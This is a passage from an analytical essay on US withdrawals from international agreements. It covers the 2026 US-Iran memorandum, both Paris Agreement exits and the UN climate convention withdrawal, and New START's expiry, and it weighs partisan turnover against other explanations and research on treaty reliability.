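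The first American step, a license for Iranian oil sales, lasted 16 days. The memorandum promised oil waivers until the sanctions ended, but the Treasury's license was set to run only through August 21, according to OFAC's *Issuance of Iran-related General License* (2026). In late June the United States accused Iran of sending drones against two ships in the strait and carried out strikes in response. The negotiators still met in Doha a few days later. On July 7, after attacks on three tankers, Washington struck again and revoked the license. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Revokes Iran Oil Waiver After Hormuz Attacks, Launches New Military Strikes*, reports that companies had ten days to wind down their business and could buy no more Iranian oil. An American official told reporters that Iran's conduct in the strait had to have consequences (AP's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian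 Oil* (2026)).

The revocation therefore resembles the exit from the INF Treaty more than the exit from the 2015 deal, since Washington blamed a breach by the other side. If Iran was behind the tanker attacks, it had broken both the ceasefire and its promise of safe passage, and the United States had good reason to stop honoring its own commitments. But the memorandum called for a monitoring body without specifying the body's members or powers. It also named no one to decide such disputes, so each government could treat its own use of force as a response to the other's.

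Starting with small steps limited the damage. When the license ended, Iran had not diluted its uranium, so it had given up much less than in 2016, and Washington had not yet permanently lifted any sanctions.

The 60 days ran out on August 17 without a final deal, although The Jerusalem Post's *US-Iran talks hit impasse as MoU's 60-day deadline expires* cites an Al Arabiya report that the two sides had agreed to extend the ceasefire. The two countries exchanged fire again at the end of the month. On September 1 Pezeshkian said that Iran would "immediately" reciprocate if the United States returned to its commitments. China Daily's *Iran urges US to honor June deal* (2026) calls the memorandum nonbinding and also reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent promised to keep up the economic pressure. Iran was asking the United States to return to a promise that was less than three months old and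 had been made by a president still in office.

In early December 2026 the two sides still had no final deal. On December 5, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations. The same day, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said the strait remained closed and vowed to break the American blockade (Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026)). He put traffic at five or six ships a day, compared with more than 3,600 a month before the war. Araghchi said Iran did not trust the United States, but that Washington could earn its trust by meeting seven Iranian demands or by taking smaller steps that would let the two sides discuss them (Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026)). The memorandum is still a proposal for talks, but its main exchange of blockade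 relief and oil sales for open shipping has stopped.

### Would a treaty have lasted?

People who blame the deal's legal form can point to how easily Trump left it. A treaty would probably have included a notice period, during which allies and Congress could have tried to change his mind. Senate approval would also have made it harder to dismiss the deal as one president's private policy. Some Republicans resented Obama for going around the Senate, so the choice of form may have reduced support for the deal.

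Making the Iran deal a treaty probably would not have kept Trump from leaving it in 2018. He had 32 months left in his term, so even a year's notice would have run out well before the next election. He left the INF Treaty, which the Senate had approved 93–5, less than a year after announcing his decision. Congress was also unlikely to stop him, because Republicans controlled both chambers and most of them had opposed the Iran deal from the beginning.

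The comparison also assumes that Obama could have had a treaty with the same terms. To win over 25 more senators, he would have needed much tougher limits on Iran, perhaps including a permanent ban on enrichment, which Iran had refused for years. His realistic options in 2015 were a weakly supported political commitment or no agreement. Myrick suggests that a deal with broader support might have been possible in a less divided Congress, but nobody knows whether Iran would have accepted it.

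Promises without legal force can last when both American parties want to keep them. Since 1987 the United States and its partners have restricted exports of missile technology under an informal understanding called the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the United States was still taking part when Trump left the Iran deal in 2018. The regime required less of the United States than the Iran deal did, since the country mostly wanted to restrict such exports anyway, and in 2020 Trump loosened his interpretation of it to sell more large drones.

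The deal's lack of support at home explains the 2018 exit better than its lack of legal force. The initial vote on an agreement is only a rough guide to that support, since the United States also left the ABM and INF treaties, which the Senate had approved by overwhelming majorities. An agreement needs people in power who still want it years later, and by 2018 the Republicans, who controlled the White House and Congress, had opposed the Iran deal for three years. Its nonbinding status made Trump's exit quicker and simpler, but he would probably have left a treaty as well.

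Neither explanation accounts for the 2026 memorandum. The same president signed it and revoked the oil license, so no change of party was involved. The memorandum was no more binding than the 2015 deal, but a Senate vote would not have settled who attacked the tankers or made either government more willing to wait for an answer before using force.

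## Leaving, rejoining and leaving again: the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement is the only one of the five agreements that the United States has rejoined. The country joined under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, making this the clearest case of each new president undoing the last one's decision. The other members kept the agreement going each time the United States left, which made it possible for Biden to rejoin.

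### What binds and what does not

The agreement's goal is to hold global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures, and to 1.5°C if possible. Each party must submit a national climate target every five years, and each target is supposed to go further than the last, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the Paris Agreement* (2025). Parties must also report their greenhouse gas emissions and progress toward their targets, and technical experts review the reports. Developed countries must also help developing countries pay for climate measures.

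Under the Paris Agreement, each government chooses its own target and has no legal duty to meet it, though it must pursue domestic measures "with the aim of" doing so. The first American target was to cut emissions 26 to 28 percent below 2005 levels by 2025. If the United States had adopted serious measures, reported accurately and still cut emissions by only 15 percent, it would have missed the target without breaching the agreement.

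This design helped Obama avoid a Senate vote. Columbia University law professor Michael Gerrard explains in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that Obama held that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the United States. Obama's position was too broad, because the duties to submit targets and to report are binding. But the Senate had already accepted a duty to report emissions when it approved the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, and Hart Energy reported that Obama argued the Paris Agreement fell under that treaty.

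Senator Mike Lee and other Republicans replied that the Senate had approved the UN climate convention on the understanding that any later agreement with targets or timetables would come back to Congress. According to The Daily Signal, Lee wanted this to apply to targets "whether deemed legally binding or not." The same Senate would not have approved a treaty with Iran, and it would almost certainly have rejected the Paris Agreement too.

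### Two exits under the same clause

Under Article 28 of the Paris Agreement, a party cannot give notice of withdrawal during its first three years, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The agreement had entered into force for the United States on November 4, 2016, so when Trump announced the withdrawal on June 1, 2017, he could not give notice for another 29 months. He did so on the first possible day, November 4, 2019, and the withdrawal took effect a year later.

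The first US withdrawal took effect the day after the 2020 election, which Trump lost to Biden. The timing was a coincidence. Article 28 makes the shortest possible membership four years, and the agreement had entered into force four days before the 2016 election. If it had entered into force 12 weeks later, the withdrawal could not have taken effect before Biden became president, and he could have canceled it.

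Trump could have left the Paris Agreement sooner by withdrawing from the 1992 convention. A party can leave the convention on one year's notice, and doing so also counts as leaving the agreement, so he could have been out of both by June 2018. The former American climate negotiator Sue Biniaz and the law professor Jean Galbraith recall in Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework* that his first administration instead stayed in the convention and took part constructively in its meetings. The long wait kept the United States in the Paris Agreement but did little to sustain its efforts, because Trump had said in his June 2017 speech that the country would stop carrying the agreement out that day.

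Biden signed the papers to rejoin on January 20, 2021, his first day in office. A new member has to wait only 30 days, so the United States rejoined on February 19, after 107 days outside the agreement. Some conservative activists had feared that a later president could reverse Trump's withdrawal with a signature, The Washington Times (2019) reported, and they wanted the Senate to vote on the agreement and defeat it first.

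Trump's January 2025 order for the second exit declared that the United States would consider its withdrawal effective as soon as it notified the United Nations. Article 28 does not allow that, so the United States was still bound by both the agreement and the convention for another year. It breached the convention in 2025 by failing to submit a mandatory report on its emissions.

| | First membership | Second membership |
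|---|---|---|
| In force for the United States | November 4, 2016 | February 19, 2021 |
| Three years completed | November 4, 2019 | February 19, 2024 |
| Trump takes office | January 20, 2017 | January 20, 2025 |
| Notice of withdrawal | November 4, 2019 | January 27, 2025 |
| Exit takes effect | November 4, 2020 | January 27, 2026 |
| Time from inauguration to exit | About 45 months | About 12 months |

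The three-year rule delayed Trump's withdrawal in his first term only because Obama had joined the agreement so late in his presidency. Biden rejoined on his first day in office, so the three years ran out while he was still president, and the rule did not delay Trump's second withdrawal. If a president rejoined in early 2029, the three years would again run out before the next president took office.

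### The memorandum of January 7, 2026

Three weeks before the second exit took effect, Trump ordered his administration to withdraw from 66 more bodies. The order followed a year-long State Department review of the country's international commitments. Published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), it lists 35 organizations outside the United Nations and 31 within it. They include the International Cotton Advisory Committee and the UN Register of Conventional Arms, to which governments report their arms sales. Trump added that he was still reviewing further findings.

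Most of the 66 bodies on the list are not treaties, so that number should not be compared with the six exits. The UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, for example, is an office of the United Nations. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, has no procedure for leaving, so a government that wants to leave stops attending, nominating scientists and paying. For UN bodies, the memorandum defined withdrawal as ending participation or funding "to the extent permitted by law."

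The climate convention, which the Senate had approved without opposition, was by far the most important item. The memorandum's loose definition left it unclear at first whether Trump meant to leave the convention formally or just ignore it, but the United Nations received formal notice of withdrawal on February 27, 2026. On February 27, 2027, the United States will become the first country to leave. Trump will still be president then, so no successor will be able to cancel the notice.

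Leaving the convention will change little in the short run, since the administration had already stopped funding it and sent no delegation to its meetings in 2025. The main effect will be to slow a future return to the Paris Agreement. Only parties to the convention can join the agreement, so a later president will have to rejoin the convention first, which takes 90 days, and then the agreement, which takes another 30. If a president started on January 20, 2029, the United States could be back in both by May 20.

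### Could a later president return without the Senate?

That schedule assumes that the president could rejoin the convention without a new vote of 67 senators. Galbraith, who made the argument about rejoining Open Skies that Biden never tested, believes the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention is still in effect. Nevitt and Patel (2026) agree in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, noting that the Senate's resolution authorized the United States to take part without limiting it to a single, unbroken membership. A president could also seek a new Senate vote or try to rejoin by executive agreement, but they consider the 1992 resolution the most likely route and the easiest to defend.

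The Yale law professor Oona Hathaway supports this view with precedents. President Carter took the country back into the International Labour Organization in 1980 without asking Congress, and both George W. Bush and Biden rejoined UNESCO after earlier presidents had left. In these cases, presidents relied on an old authorization after an exit. But Congress had originally authorized both memberships by ordinary legislation, so they are weaker precedents for rejoining a treaty that needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

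Joanna Depledge, who studies climate negotiations at the University of Cambridge, thinks by contrast that the Senate would have to approve the convention again, so there is "no way back now." Gerrard is more cautious. He told Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, that no court has ever decided whether a withdrawal cancels the Senate's consent. He also told Inside Climate News that judges who treat leaving a treaty as a political question might treat rejoining it the same way.

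Galbraith has the better case. Nothing in the 1992 resolution supports the idea that it lapsed, and courts' reluctance to stop presidents from leaving treaties would also help a president who wanted to return. But a future president might hesitate to base a major policy on an untested theory, and other governments would have another reason to doubt that American membership was secure.

Congress could settle the matter by passing a law. On January 28, 2026, the day after the second Paris exit took effect, 24 Republican senators introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*. It would require the Senate's approval to enter or re-enter any international climate agreement, including the Paris Agreement, and ban federal spending on agreements without that approval. The bill had poor prospects because it would probably need 60 votes, according to Argus Media, and Republicans held 53 seats. The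 Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections made passage even less likely.

### What the other members did

The United States was still the only country that had ever left the Paris Agreement when its second exit took effect in January 2026, Schonhardt reported. Some observers had feared, when Trump announced the first exit, that other countries would follow. After the January memorandum, the European Union promised to continue working with other nations, according to AFP's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback* (2026). In June, China, the European Union and Canada jointly hosted a climate meeting in Brussels. China's environment minister, Huang Runqiu, said there that the absence of some countries would not stop or slow the process, the Thai news site RYT9 reported. The annual UN climate conference went ahead in Turkey in November.

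Research on earlier withdrawals suggests that leaving and later rejoining is normal. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) found that in 40 percent of cases, the country that left later came back. The paper followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. It also tested whether an announced withdrawal made an organization more likely to die the following year, after allowing for its region, purpose, size and other characteristics, and found no clear effect on average.

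An organization's risk of dying did vary with who left. It was about five times as high when a founding member withdrew, although the margin of error runs from about 1.4 times to almost 20. When an economically powerful member withdrew, the estimated risk was practically zero. An estimate that extreme probably means that no organization in the data happened to die the year after such an exit, so it would be unwise to conclude that losing a rich member is good for an organization. The United States helped found the climate regime and is also its richest member, so the two results point in different directions.

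An agreement could also survive by this study's definition while achieving nothing. An organization counted as alive if it had at least three members and a secretariat and held a full meeting once every ten years.

Heinkelmann-Wild's *After Exit* (2021) covers only American withdrawals from multilateral institutions and counts 115 between 1945 and 2020. He defines withdrawal broadly, including cutting off funds and the Senate's rejection of the nuclear test ban. He argues that an institution is more likely to survive if other powerful members are willing to lead it, or if it has resources and legitimacy of its own, and his statistical analysis supports both explanations. An institution is more likely to decay if the United States controls something the other members need. He classes the Iran deal as decayed and the Paris Agreement as resilient, because the agreement's members developed its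 rules further after Trump withdrew.

Britain, France and Germany wanted to save the Iran deal but could not protect their companies from American sanctions. By contrast, countries did not need American permission to set climate targets or build wind farms. Targets under the Paris Agreement also do not depend on one another, so an American exit did not automatically release other countries from theirs. The United States can still obstruct climate policy from outside the agreement. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs and visa restrictions against supporters of a plan to cut emissions from shipping, and the governments negotiating it postponed a decision.

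There is less evidence about whether the other parties lowered their ambitions. A UN review in 2022 found that 74 percent of the parties with new or updated targets had strengthened them. This does not show that the first exit was harmless, because the United States had returned by then and each new target is supposed to improve on the last under the agreement. The UN's 2024 review found that the combined ambition of all the targets had stagnated, but it came out before Trump won his second term, so the second exit cannot have caused the stagnation.

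The effect on emissions could be large if the United States stopped trying to cut them. In a 2024 study cited by the Congressional Research Service, the economists Mario Larch and Joschka Wanner estimated that if every country except the United States met its target, the global reduction would be 38 percent smaller than promised. That figure measures the effect of missing the American target rather than of leaving the agreement, since the United States could miss its target while remaining a member. Two other researchers argued in 2018 that American emissions were unlikely to rise after an exit because power companies were already replacing coal with gas and wind.

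The other members have also had to replace American money. The United States normally paid about 22 percent of the convention secretariat's core budget, and Michael Bloomberg and other philanthropists have promised to cover the gap. The Trump administration also canceled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which helps developing countries, and nobody has offered to replace that money. Biniaz also expects negotiations to become harder, because American diplomats often brokered compromises between the other parties.

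### Public support after an exit

An exit can also change what voters think of an agreement. *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes an experiment that the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate ran in the United States in early January 2025. They told some people that experts expected the country to leave the Paris Agreement, others that experts expected it to stay, and others that the outcome was uncertain. Those who read that an exit was likely supported the agreement less, and the effect was strongest among people aligned with Trump.

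After Trump ordered the withdrawal, the researchers questioned some of the same people again and found that the share of Republicans who supported the agreement had fallen by 9.3 percentage points. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because much else in Trump's first weeks back in office could have affected Republicans' views. But both results suggest that withdrawing from an agreement reduces support for it in the president's party.

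In a similar experiment in Argentina, news of the American withdrawal slightly reduced concern about the climate but did not meaningfully change support for the Paris Agreement. News that Argentina itself might leave did reduce that support. Argentines seem to have been influenced more by their own government than by the American one, which may help explain why no other country followed the United States out of the agreement.

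### Does easy re-entry repair the damage?

The first Paris exit was highly reversible, meaning that the United States could undo it quickly and completely and restore the agreement on its old terms. Biden did not need anyone's permission to rejoin, and the other members had not changed the terms in a way that kept the United States out. The United States did not miss an annual conference while it was out, because the pandemic had postponed the 2020 meeting by a year. By contrast, Biden could not restore the INF Treaty without Russia, or undo what Iran's engineers had learned after 2018.

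Easy re-entry repaired most of the formal damage, and the other members would have been worse off if the United States had been unable to return in 2021. But it did not make the next exit less likely. Suppose that each party has an even chance of winning every presidential election, that Democrats always rejoin and that Republicans always leave. If a Democrat rejoined in 2029, the United States would have a one-in-four chance of staying in for ten years, because Democrats would have to win again in both 2032 and 2036. That chance would be the same however long it took to return after an exit.

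The ease of rejoining may even encourage exits, since a president who knows that a successor can easily return has less reason to worry about the consequences of leaving. Opponents of the agreement see that ease as a threat. The activists who wanted a Senate vote in 2019 and the senators behind the 2026 bill were both trying to make an exit last. Leaving the convention will also make a return slower and legally riskier, whether or not Trump intended that.

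The gap between how long a promise runs and how long a president serves is widest for emissions targets. On December 19, 2024, Biden announced a target of cutting US emissions to 61–66 percent below 2005 levels by 2035. He had 32 days left in office, and his successor had already taken the country out of the agreement once. Other governments had little reason to plan around the target, even though submitting one was among the few things the agreement strictly required. Nevitt and Patel call the pattern "climate whiplash" and argue that neither allies nor adversaries can rely on commitments that may vanish with each change of administration. Some Democrats accept part of this criticism. Representative Yassamin Ansari, who attended the November 2026 climate conference, acknowledged that trust had suffered and thought the country would need a Democratic president in 2029 to lead on climate again,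 according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

How much an American withdrawal matters depends on how much the other members rely on American participation. A country that has set its own climate target and built solar farms still has cheaper power and cleaner air if the United States leaves for four years. A developing country that planned a project around American money may have to abandon it. A country that has destroyed missiles or shipped out its uranium under an arms agreement faces a greater risk, because four years may be long enough for its rival to gain an advantage that would remain even if a later president rejoined.

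## How far partisan turnover explains the withdrawals

Partisan turnover only partly explains the withdrawals. Two Republican presidents, George W. Bush and Donald Trump, ordered all six exits, and each had taken over from a Democrat. But Republicans had signed the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties. Only the exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement reversed a Democrat's decision, and Paris is the only one of the five agreements that a Democrat later rejoined.

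### Turnover and the competing explanations

Partisan turnover is a change in the party that holds the presidency. According to the turnover hypothesis, an agreement ends because a president of the other party takes office, and it would have survived if the same party had kept the White House. If this is right, withdrawals should come soon after a change of party, mostly from agreements that the other party made, and under Democrats as well as Republicans.

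At least three other explanations could produce a similar record. If Republicans distrust such agreements regardless of who signed them, they would leave their own party's treaties too, and Democrats would leave few. If Trump dislikes the agreements more than his party does, the exits would cluster in his years. If American interests have changed, a Democrat would eventually have left as well and would not want to return.

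A foreign government would draw a different lesson from each explanation. If turnover is the cause, every agreement is at risk whenever the White House changes parties. If the cause is Republican distrust, the danger comes only when a Republican wins the presidency. If it is Trump himself, most of the danger should pass when his term ends in January 2029. If it is a change in American interests, the government should pay more attention to the military balance than to election polls.

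### Testing them against the six exits

The table shows the number of changes of party while each agreement was in force for the United States, and the time between the last change and the announcement of the exit.

| Exit | Party that made the agreement | Changes of party survived | Time from last change to announcement | What the next Democratic president did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Republican | 3 | 11 months | Did not seek a return |
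| Paris Agreement, first exit | Democratic | 0 | 4 months | Rejoined |
| Iran nuclear deal | Democratic | 0 | 16 months | Tried to restore it and failed |
| INF Treaty | Republican | 3 | 21 months | Did not restore it |
| Open Skies Treaty | Republican | 1 | 40 months | Declined to rejoin |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | Democratic | 0 | Same day | No Democrat has held office since |

Trump withdrew from the Democratic agreements first, as the turnover hypothesis predicts, but the hypothesis fails for Democrats. Counting each agreement separately, the presidency passed from a Republican to a Democrat five times while an agreement was in force, and the United States stayed in every time. It passed from a Democrat to a Republican eight times, and the new president withdrew in six of those cases. A Democrat has ended a major Republican treaty at least once, when Carter gave up the Eisenhower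 administration's defense treaty with Taiwan. He did so to complete the opening to China that Nixon had begun, so changed interests explain that case better than turnover does.

Republican distrust explains the one-sided record better. *Polarization and US foreign policy* (Friedrichs and Tama, 2022) summarizes Florian Böller's study of 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. Böller found that the strength of conservative treaty skeptics in the Senate helped turn the United States from a promoter of arms control into an obstacle to it after the Cold War, while the president's party seemed to matter less. This helps explain why Republicans came to abandon treaties that Nixon and Reagan had signed. But distrust alone doesn't explain why Reagan stayed in the ABM Treaty while planning a missile shield, or why George W. Bush kept the INF Treaty for eight years and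 signed a new arms treaty with Putin.

Trump's own preferences clearly mattered. Before him, Republicans who took over from Democrats kept one of these agreements in two of three cases, whereas Trump left in all five. Still, the Iran and Paris exits didn't depend on him, because almost any Republican elected in 2016 would have faced pressure to leave both agreements. Forty-seven Republican senators had warned Iran in 2015 that the next president could revoke the deal. Trump's role was probably larger in the exits from the INF and Open Skies treaties, which European allies wanted to keep.

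Polls cannot easily separate the party from its leader. Riehl, in *Polarization, the Open Skies Treaty, and the Future of U.S. Treaty Commitments*, reports a survey of 1,026 Americans that a laboratory at Western Kentucky University ran in July 2020. Everyone read a description of the Open Skies Treaty and learned that the United States intended to leave. Some also read the Pentagon's complaint about Russian violations, some read a Democratic committee chairman's defense of the treaty, and some read both. Riehl compares the average result with polls on three other exits:

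| Agreement | Republicans who supported leaving | Democrats who opposed leaving |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | 73% | 74% |
| Open Skies Treaty | 67.7% | 74.5% |
| Paris Agreement | 67% | 80% |
| Iran nuclear deal | 51% | 84% |

Republicans were more eager to leave Reagan's INF Treaty than Obama's Iran deal, the opposite of what one would expect if they mainly objected to the other party's agreements. The polls may have used different wording, though, and the Open Skies respondents came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They also learned of the government's decision before giving an opinion. Probably few Americans had ever thought about observation flights, so many Republicans may simply have sided with Trump. Riehl gives no separate results for the four groups, so the survey doesn't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

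Changed interests best explain why Democrats did not undo the exits from the three treaties. Biden came to share Trump's complaints about Russia, and his administration planned to station formerly banned missiles in Germany. However, Biden could not have revived the INF Treaty without Russia, which weakens this evidence. United Nations University's *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (2026) adds that countries that leave such bodies are often losing power relative to others. This plausibly explains the INF exit, given China's missile build-up, but not the exit from the ABM Treaty, which the United States left when it was unusually strong.

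The 2000 election helps separate the effect of partisan turnover from that of national interest. Bush won the presidency by 537 votes in Florida, and American interests would have been the same if Al Gore had won. Clinton had defended the ABM Treaty that September, and Gore, his vice president, would probably have spent longer seeking an amendment. The change of party therefore affected when and how the United States left the treaty, even though Nixon, a Republican, had signed it and both parties wanted some kind of missile defense.

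Partisan turnover in the strict sense, where one party undoes the other's work, explains the Iran exit and both Paris exits well. The three treaty exits probably also required a Republican victory, at least to happen when they did, but Republicans did not leave those treaties because of which party had made them. A foreign government trying to predict an exit should therefore consider whether the party likely to win next already opposes the agreement, as well as whether the White House is likely to change hands.

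### New START, from Obama to Trump's second term

New START is a harder test of the partisan explanation, because a Democratic president signed it and it survived a Republican president's whole first term. President Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed it in April 2010. That December the Senate approved it 71–26, with 13 Republicans in favor. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on a total of 700 deployed land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers, and let each inspect the other's bases. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years.

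By mid-2020 many observers thought Trump would abandon New START too. William Burns, a former diplomat who had negotiated with Iran, suggested in *Polarized Politics Has Infected American Diplomacy* (The Atlantic, 2020) that it might be next. Riehl expected a Democratic president to extend the treaty and a Republican to leave it. Trump's administration tried to bring China into nuclear talks, but the effort failed in 2020, and he left office having neither extended New START nor withdrawn from it.

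The change of party in the White House in 2021 kept New START in force. Biden agreed with Putin to extend the treaty for the full five years, which required no new Senate vote. The extension took effect on February 3, 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired. If Trump had won the 2020 election, the treaty would probably have ended that month or continued briefly on other terms.

Russia did the next serious damage to New START in February 2023, when Putin suspended its participation without withdrawing, blaming Western military support for Ukraine (The Moscow Times, 2026). Russia stopped allowing inspections but said it would stay within the limits on warheads and launchers. On September 22, 2025, Putin offered to keep observing those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump called this a "good idea" but never formally replied (Liang, 2026).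 In January 2026 he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires" (DW, 2026).

New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century, according to AP's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026). Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated," complained that it was "being grossly violated," and asked for a "new, improved, and modernized" one. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, criticized the treaty for leaving out Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons and argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense (RFE/RL, 2026).

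Negotiators had reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi, but the two governments did not announce one. On February 11 Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. China refused to join disarmament talks and said Russia and the United States should cut first. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Russia and the United States were not discussing the subject and that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

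Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said their declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply (Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026)). China has little reason to accept limits soon, since it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each (AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026)).

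Partisan turnover explains only part of New START's history. The treaty allowed no second extension, so it would also have expired in February 2026 under a Democratic president. That president could have accepted Putin's offer, and Democrats in both chambers introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate a successor. But any president would have had to deal with Russia's suspension of the treaty and China's growing arsenal. Trump also gave very similar reasons for leaving the INF Treaty, which Reagan had signed, so he probably did not let New START lapse mainly because Obama had signed it.

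### How rarely states leave agreements

The United States has kept some agreements through changes of party in the White House, so looking only at withdrawals could lead us to mistake partisan turnover for their cause. The INF Treaty and New START were both in force when Trump took over from Obama in 2017, but he withdrew only from the INF Treaty. George H. W. Bush signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Clinton won the Senate's approval for it in 1997. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in 2023, after five changes of party since the signing.

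States rarely withdraw from treaties. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* examines 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 through 2010. States ratified them 74,255 times and withdrew 1,430 times, or about once for every 52 ratifications. Many of those withdrawals were coordinated. One state left while others remained bound in only 572 cases, or about one for every 130 ratifications. Security agreements made up more than 9 percent of the treaties but only 4 percent of the cases in which a state was the first to leave a treaty. The figures exclude treaties between two countries and don't count governments that stop complying without formally leaving.

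In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen found more than 4,800 withdrawals in a United Nations archive of treaties from 1919 to 2019, or about 48 a year across all countries. Withdrawals peaked during upheavals such as decolonization and the end of the Cold War. The countries most prone to leave included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, even after adjusting for how many treaties they had joined. Some exits reflect well on the state that leaves, as when countries with strong women's rights were especially likely to abandon old labor conventions that kept women out of certain jobs in the name of protecting them.

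The United States is party to thousands of international agreements, most of them on narrow subjects such as taxes, extradition or air services. Even if there were only 3,000, the five agreements would be about 0.17 percent of the total. Heinkelmann-Wild's *ExitUS Dataset* counts more than 160 cases since 1945, or about two a year, in which the country withdrew its support from an international agreement or organization. He found that they were not confined to recent years or to presidents known for acting alone. According to his contribution to the *Munich Security Report 2025*, withdrawals in Trump's first term were at a similar level to those under Clinton.

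The similar number of withdrawals is evidence against explaining them simply by Republicans or Trump, but it only measures how often presidents withdrew. Heinkelmann-Wild defines withdrawal broadly, and a count gives a minor commission the same weight as the INF Treaty, so it doesn't show that Clinton left no arms control treaty.

The record of American arms treaties with Russia is a better guide to whether a rival can rely on a new security agreement than the average for all treaties, which includes thousands of tax and aviation agreements. Since 2001, five treaties have limited American and Russian strategic weapons, intermediate-range missiles or missile defenses, and none is still in force. The United States withdrew from only two, the ABM and INF treaties. START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, expired in 2009. New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in 2011 and later expired. Five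 treaties are too few to give a reliable rate of withdrawal.

### Polarization and the reliability of democracies

Many political scientists used to expect democracies to keep their commitments even though they change leaders often. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied bilateral alliances from 1919 to 2001. A new leader with different domestic supporters made a nondemocratic country more likely to end an alliance early, but had no effect in democracies.

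Michaela Mattes and Ashley Leeds later found a similar pattern in votes at the United Nations and in economic sanctions, but not in trade, where democracies also changed course. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes 2023) gives two reasons for the stability. A democratic leader needs the support of a large part of the population, so one leader's supporters overlap with the next one's. Legislatures, courts and officials can also block or slow a change. In Trump's first term, for example, Congress prevented him from lifting sanctions on Russia and voted overwhelmingly to support NATO, and he did not leave the alliance.

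These findings may not apply to agreements with rivals. Allies usually share an enemy, whereas an arms control treaty restricts weapons that one side may later want. The protections Mattes describes were also weak in the six exits. Presidents needed no one's permission to leave, and Trump did not need the votes of many people who supported Obama's climate policy or his deal with Iran.

Even for alliances, the evidence is mixed. Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, looked at whether allies intervened rather than how long their alliances lasted. They concluded that democracies were less reliable and suggested that regular turnover of governments was part of the reason. Both findings could be right, since a country can remain in an alliance for decades and still fail to fight when an ally needs it.

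Polarization, the growing distance and hostility between the parties, may also have weakened whatever advantage democracies once had. In a 2018 article, the Stanford political scientist Kenneth Schultz argued that polarization makes treaties harder to approve, prevents the parties from learning from shared failures, and causes sharp policy swings when the White House changes hands. During the nuclear talks, an Iranian diplomat asked Burns why another administration would not simply abandon the agreement. Burns answered, without complete conviction, that the American system would uphold it if everyone complied, but he later admitted he had been wrong.

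*Polarization and International Politics* (Myrick 2025) explains how polarization makes a democracy's commitments less reliable. Democracies are supposed to be reliable because voters and other politicians can punish a leader who breaks a promise. As the parties move apart, voters care less about how a president leaves an agreement and more about getting the policy they want, and Congress becomes less able to restrain the president. Presidents who cannot win two thirds of the Senate then rely on executive agreements and political commitments, which are easier to abandon than treaties.

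Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to imagine an international crisis. Half read that Kamala Harris was president and half that Trump was, but the president's response was the same. People tended to approve of the response when the president was from their own party and disapprove when the president was from the other, and strong partisans showed the largest difference. The experiment tested crises, not treaty withdrawals, but it suggests that a president who leaves an agreement would lose little support among his own voters. Myrick also observes that most Republicans supported Trump's 2026 war with Iran, although he had campaigned on an "America First" foreign policy. If voters follow their leader this readily, one president's preferences can soon look like his party's lasting views.

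In *The Myth of a Bipartisan Golden Age for U.S. Foreign Policy*, Friedman (2024) argues that the parties still share the consensus they had under Truman and Eisenhower. Both parties then supported a strong military, alliances, trade and international institutions, and Friedman finds that most Democrats and Republicans still support all four. In his view, foreign policy became more divisive because later presidents attempted much more. The parties never agreed on large investments to stop climate change, for example, so their fight over it did not end an earlier consensus. He treats Trump's hostility to NATO and free trade as largely personal, noting that both chambers of Congress had unanimously rebuked him over NATO.

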